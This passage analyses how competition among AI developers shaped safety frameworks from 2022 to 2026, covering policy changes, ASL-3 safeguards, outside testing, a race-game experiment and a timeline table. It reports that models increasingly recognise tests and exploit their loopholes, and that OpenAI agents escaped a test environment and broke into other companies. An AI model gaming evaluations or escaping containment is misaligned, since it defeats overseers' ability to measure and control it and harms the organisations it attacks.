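OpenAI's framework changed in similarly mixed ways. In 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion, such as a model's ability to manipulate voters, as a severe risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that its usage rules already banned political manipulation. Those reasons concern what the framework should cover, whereas the clause on rivals is openly about competition. Google abandoned its weapons pledge, which was clear and workable, and replaced it with nothing comparable.

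### Where safeguards grew stronger

Several safeguards became stronger between 2022 and 2025, so competition did not always weaken caution. Anthropic's policy required it to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise, and it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. It therefore released the model in May 2025 with the ASL-3 protections, including classifiers that block dangerous requests about such weapons. The policy clearly changed what Anthropic did, but the protections were ready in time for the launch, so the company still did not have to show that it would delay a release to put them in place.

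OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user. The company had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice make a biological weapon, but it applied the safeguards that its framework requires for such a system. Eight days earlier, xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report. OpenAI could have cited that release as a reason to relax its own safeguards, but it announced no such change.

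Outsiders also test frontier models more than they did in 2022, when no government had an institute to do so. Britain founded one in November 2023 and the United States soon followed. The two institutes jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases in late 2024. In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results.

More testing does not necessarily make a model's safety more certain. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. The new protections also barely affected most customers, because few people ask how to make a pathogen. The withheld models and training pauses of 2026 were more expensive, so they are better evidence that some caution survived.

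### An experiment on falling behind

Developers that loosen their rules often say they fear falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in that position in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited 338 people online and paired them as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more at once:

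| A player's points for the round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After that it had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner, or a player who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was

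$$q = p_{\max} \times \frac{\text{rounds in which the player chose Unsafe}}{\text{all rounds}}$$

The researchers set the maximum, *p*max, at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a player who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds and won had a 20% chance of losing everything.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that people who generally liked risk would choose Unsafe more often. Neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns, which makes their positive findings less reliable, since anyone who searches enough data will find some patterns by chance.

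Most consistently, people copied their rivals. If the players were level and both had been choosing Safe, an Unsafe choice by one multiplied the odds that the other would choose Unsafe in the next round by about 1.8 or 1.9. Falling behind had a weaker effect. In one version of the analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. If position had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. In another version, which left out what the players had done in the first round, that probability was 11%.

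The effect also depended on the player's last choice. According to the same estimates, players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again the further ahead they were. Some players therefore kept taking risks after those risks had put them ahead. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers on average, as expected in a game where Unsafe is faster. The title of Fernández Domingos and Han's paper therefore overstates its evidence.

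### How far the result applies to companies

The experiment leaves out much of what makes AI development dangerous. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an unsafe AI system could hurt everyone. Two players who both chose Unsafe also earned more in each round than two who both chose Safe, so apart from the setbacks they had no reason to prefer that both choose Safe. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. The participants also had no employees, regulators or reputations to consider. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute funded Han's work on the project, though the researchers reported that their main predictions had failed.

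The copying does resemble what companies have put in writing. OpenAI's clause lets it lower its safeguards if a rival is careless, and Anthropic promises in its appendix to match careful rivals. In February 2025, Google added to its safety framework that following its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three policies depend on how competitors behave, regardless of who is ahead.

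The dates allow a rough test of the effect of a developer's position. The table lists the main changes in chronological order and shows whether the developer had the highest ECI score at the time. The last column also counts models the developer had not yet released, which requires some guesswork.

| Date | Change | Ahead among public models? | Ahead with unreleased models included? |
|---|---|---|---|
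| Early 2023 | Google speeds up its reviews | No | No |
| May 2024 | OpenAI tests GPT-4o in about a week | Yes | Probably |
| Feb 2025 | Google drops its weapons pledge | No | Probably not |
| Mar 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card | Not until that release | Probably not |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI adds its clause on rivals | No | Probably, since o3 came out the next day |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows its security standard | No | Probably not |
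| May 2025 | Anthropic applies ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 | No | Probably not |
| Jul 2025 | OpenAI adds safeguards to ChatGPT agent | Yes | Probably |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic drops its unilateral pledge | No | Probably |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview | No | Probably |
| Aug–Sep 2026 | OpenAI pauses training | Second, then first | Probably |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic delays its next model | Yes | Probably |

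Judging by public models, the developer was behind in six of the seven cases where it loosened a rule. This is weak evidence that falling behind erodes caution, because two of any three companies are always behind the leader. Even if position made no difference, the developer would be behind in six or more of seven cases about a quarter of the time. When unreleased models are included, the number falls to four, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

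Leading seems to matter more for restraint. Counting unreleased models, the developer was probably ahead in four of the five cases where it added safeguards or held something back. Chance would produce that result only about 5% of the time. This is still weak evidence, because there are so few cases and some choice over which to include. But it fits with the fact that a developer with a lead can wait without losing first place, and with Anthropic's current policy, in which the company promises to delay only as far as its lead allows or to match careful competitors.

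A company's competitive position does not fully explain how cautious it is. OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026 after its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into at least two other companies. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios. OpenAI had been near the front for years without pausing training, so the break-ins explain the pause better than its position does.
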